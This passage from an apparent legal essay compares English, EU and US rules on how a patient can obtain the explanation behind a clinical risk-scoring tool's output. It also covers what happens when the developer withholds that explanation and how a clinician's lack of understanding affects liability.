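The three legal systems differ most in what they do about an explanation that the developer has and the clinician lacks.

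| | Can the patient obtain the explanation? | What if the developer withholds it? | Can a contract with the hospital protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Through court-ordered disclosure of documents | A judge may draw an inference against it if it is a defendant and had a duty to keep or produce the evidence | It may affect what duty the developer owes, but it cannot bar a negligence claim by a patient who never agreed to it |
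| European Union, new rules | Yes, once the claim is plausible | The court presumes a defect | No |
| United States | Through documents and sworn testimony before trial | The court can penalise it | Sometimes, as the Alabama case suggests |

The EU's rules suit this situation best. They make the company bear the consequences if it withholds information, and they do not require the patient to prove that anyone was careless. But no court has applied them yet, and judges will have to decide how much evidence makes a claim plausible. A woman who knows only that software rated her low risk may need a doctor to point out the beta-blocker before she can make a plausible claim.

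Under English and American law, a patient can also get an explanation of the score through the courts, but she usually has to sue the developer to get it. If she sues only the hospital, she may learn that the staff followed the score but never learn why it was low. Her lawyers therefore have good reason to sue the developer too, even where that claim is harder to win.

A clinician's lack of understanding affects liability less predictably. It may excuse a nurse who followed accepted practice with a well-tested tool, or count against a hospital that let an unexplained score delay care for a patient who looked ill. In Berz's view, when an output has no intelligible reason, the clinician has less duty to follow it and more duty to check it. A hospital that wants to defend its staff should therefore record the score, what else they knew about the patient, and why they acted as they did.
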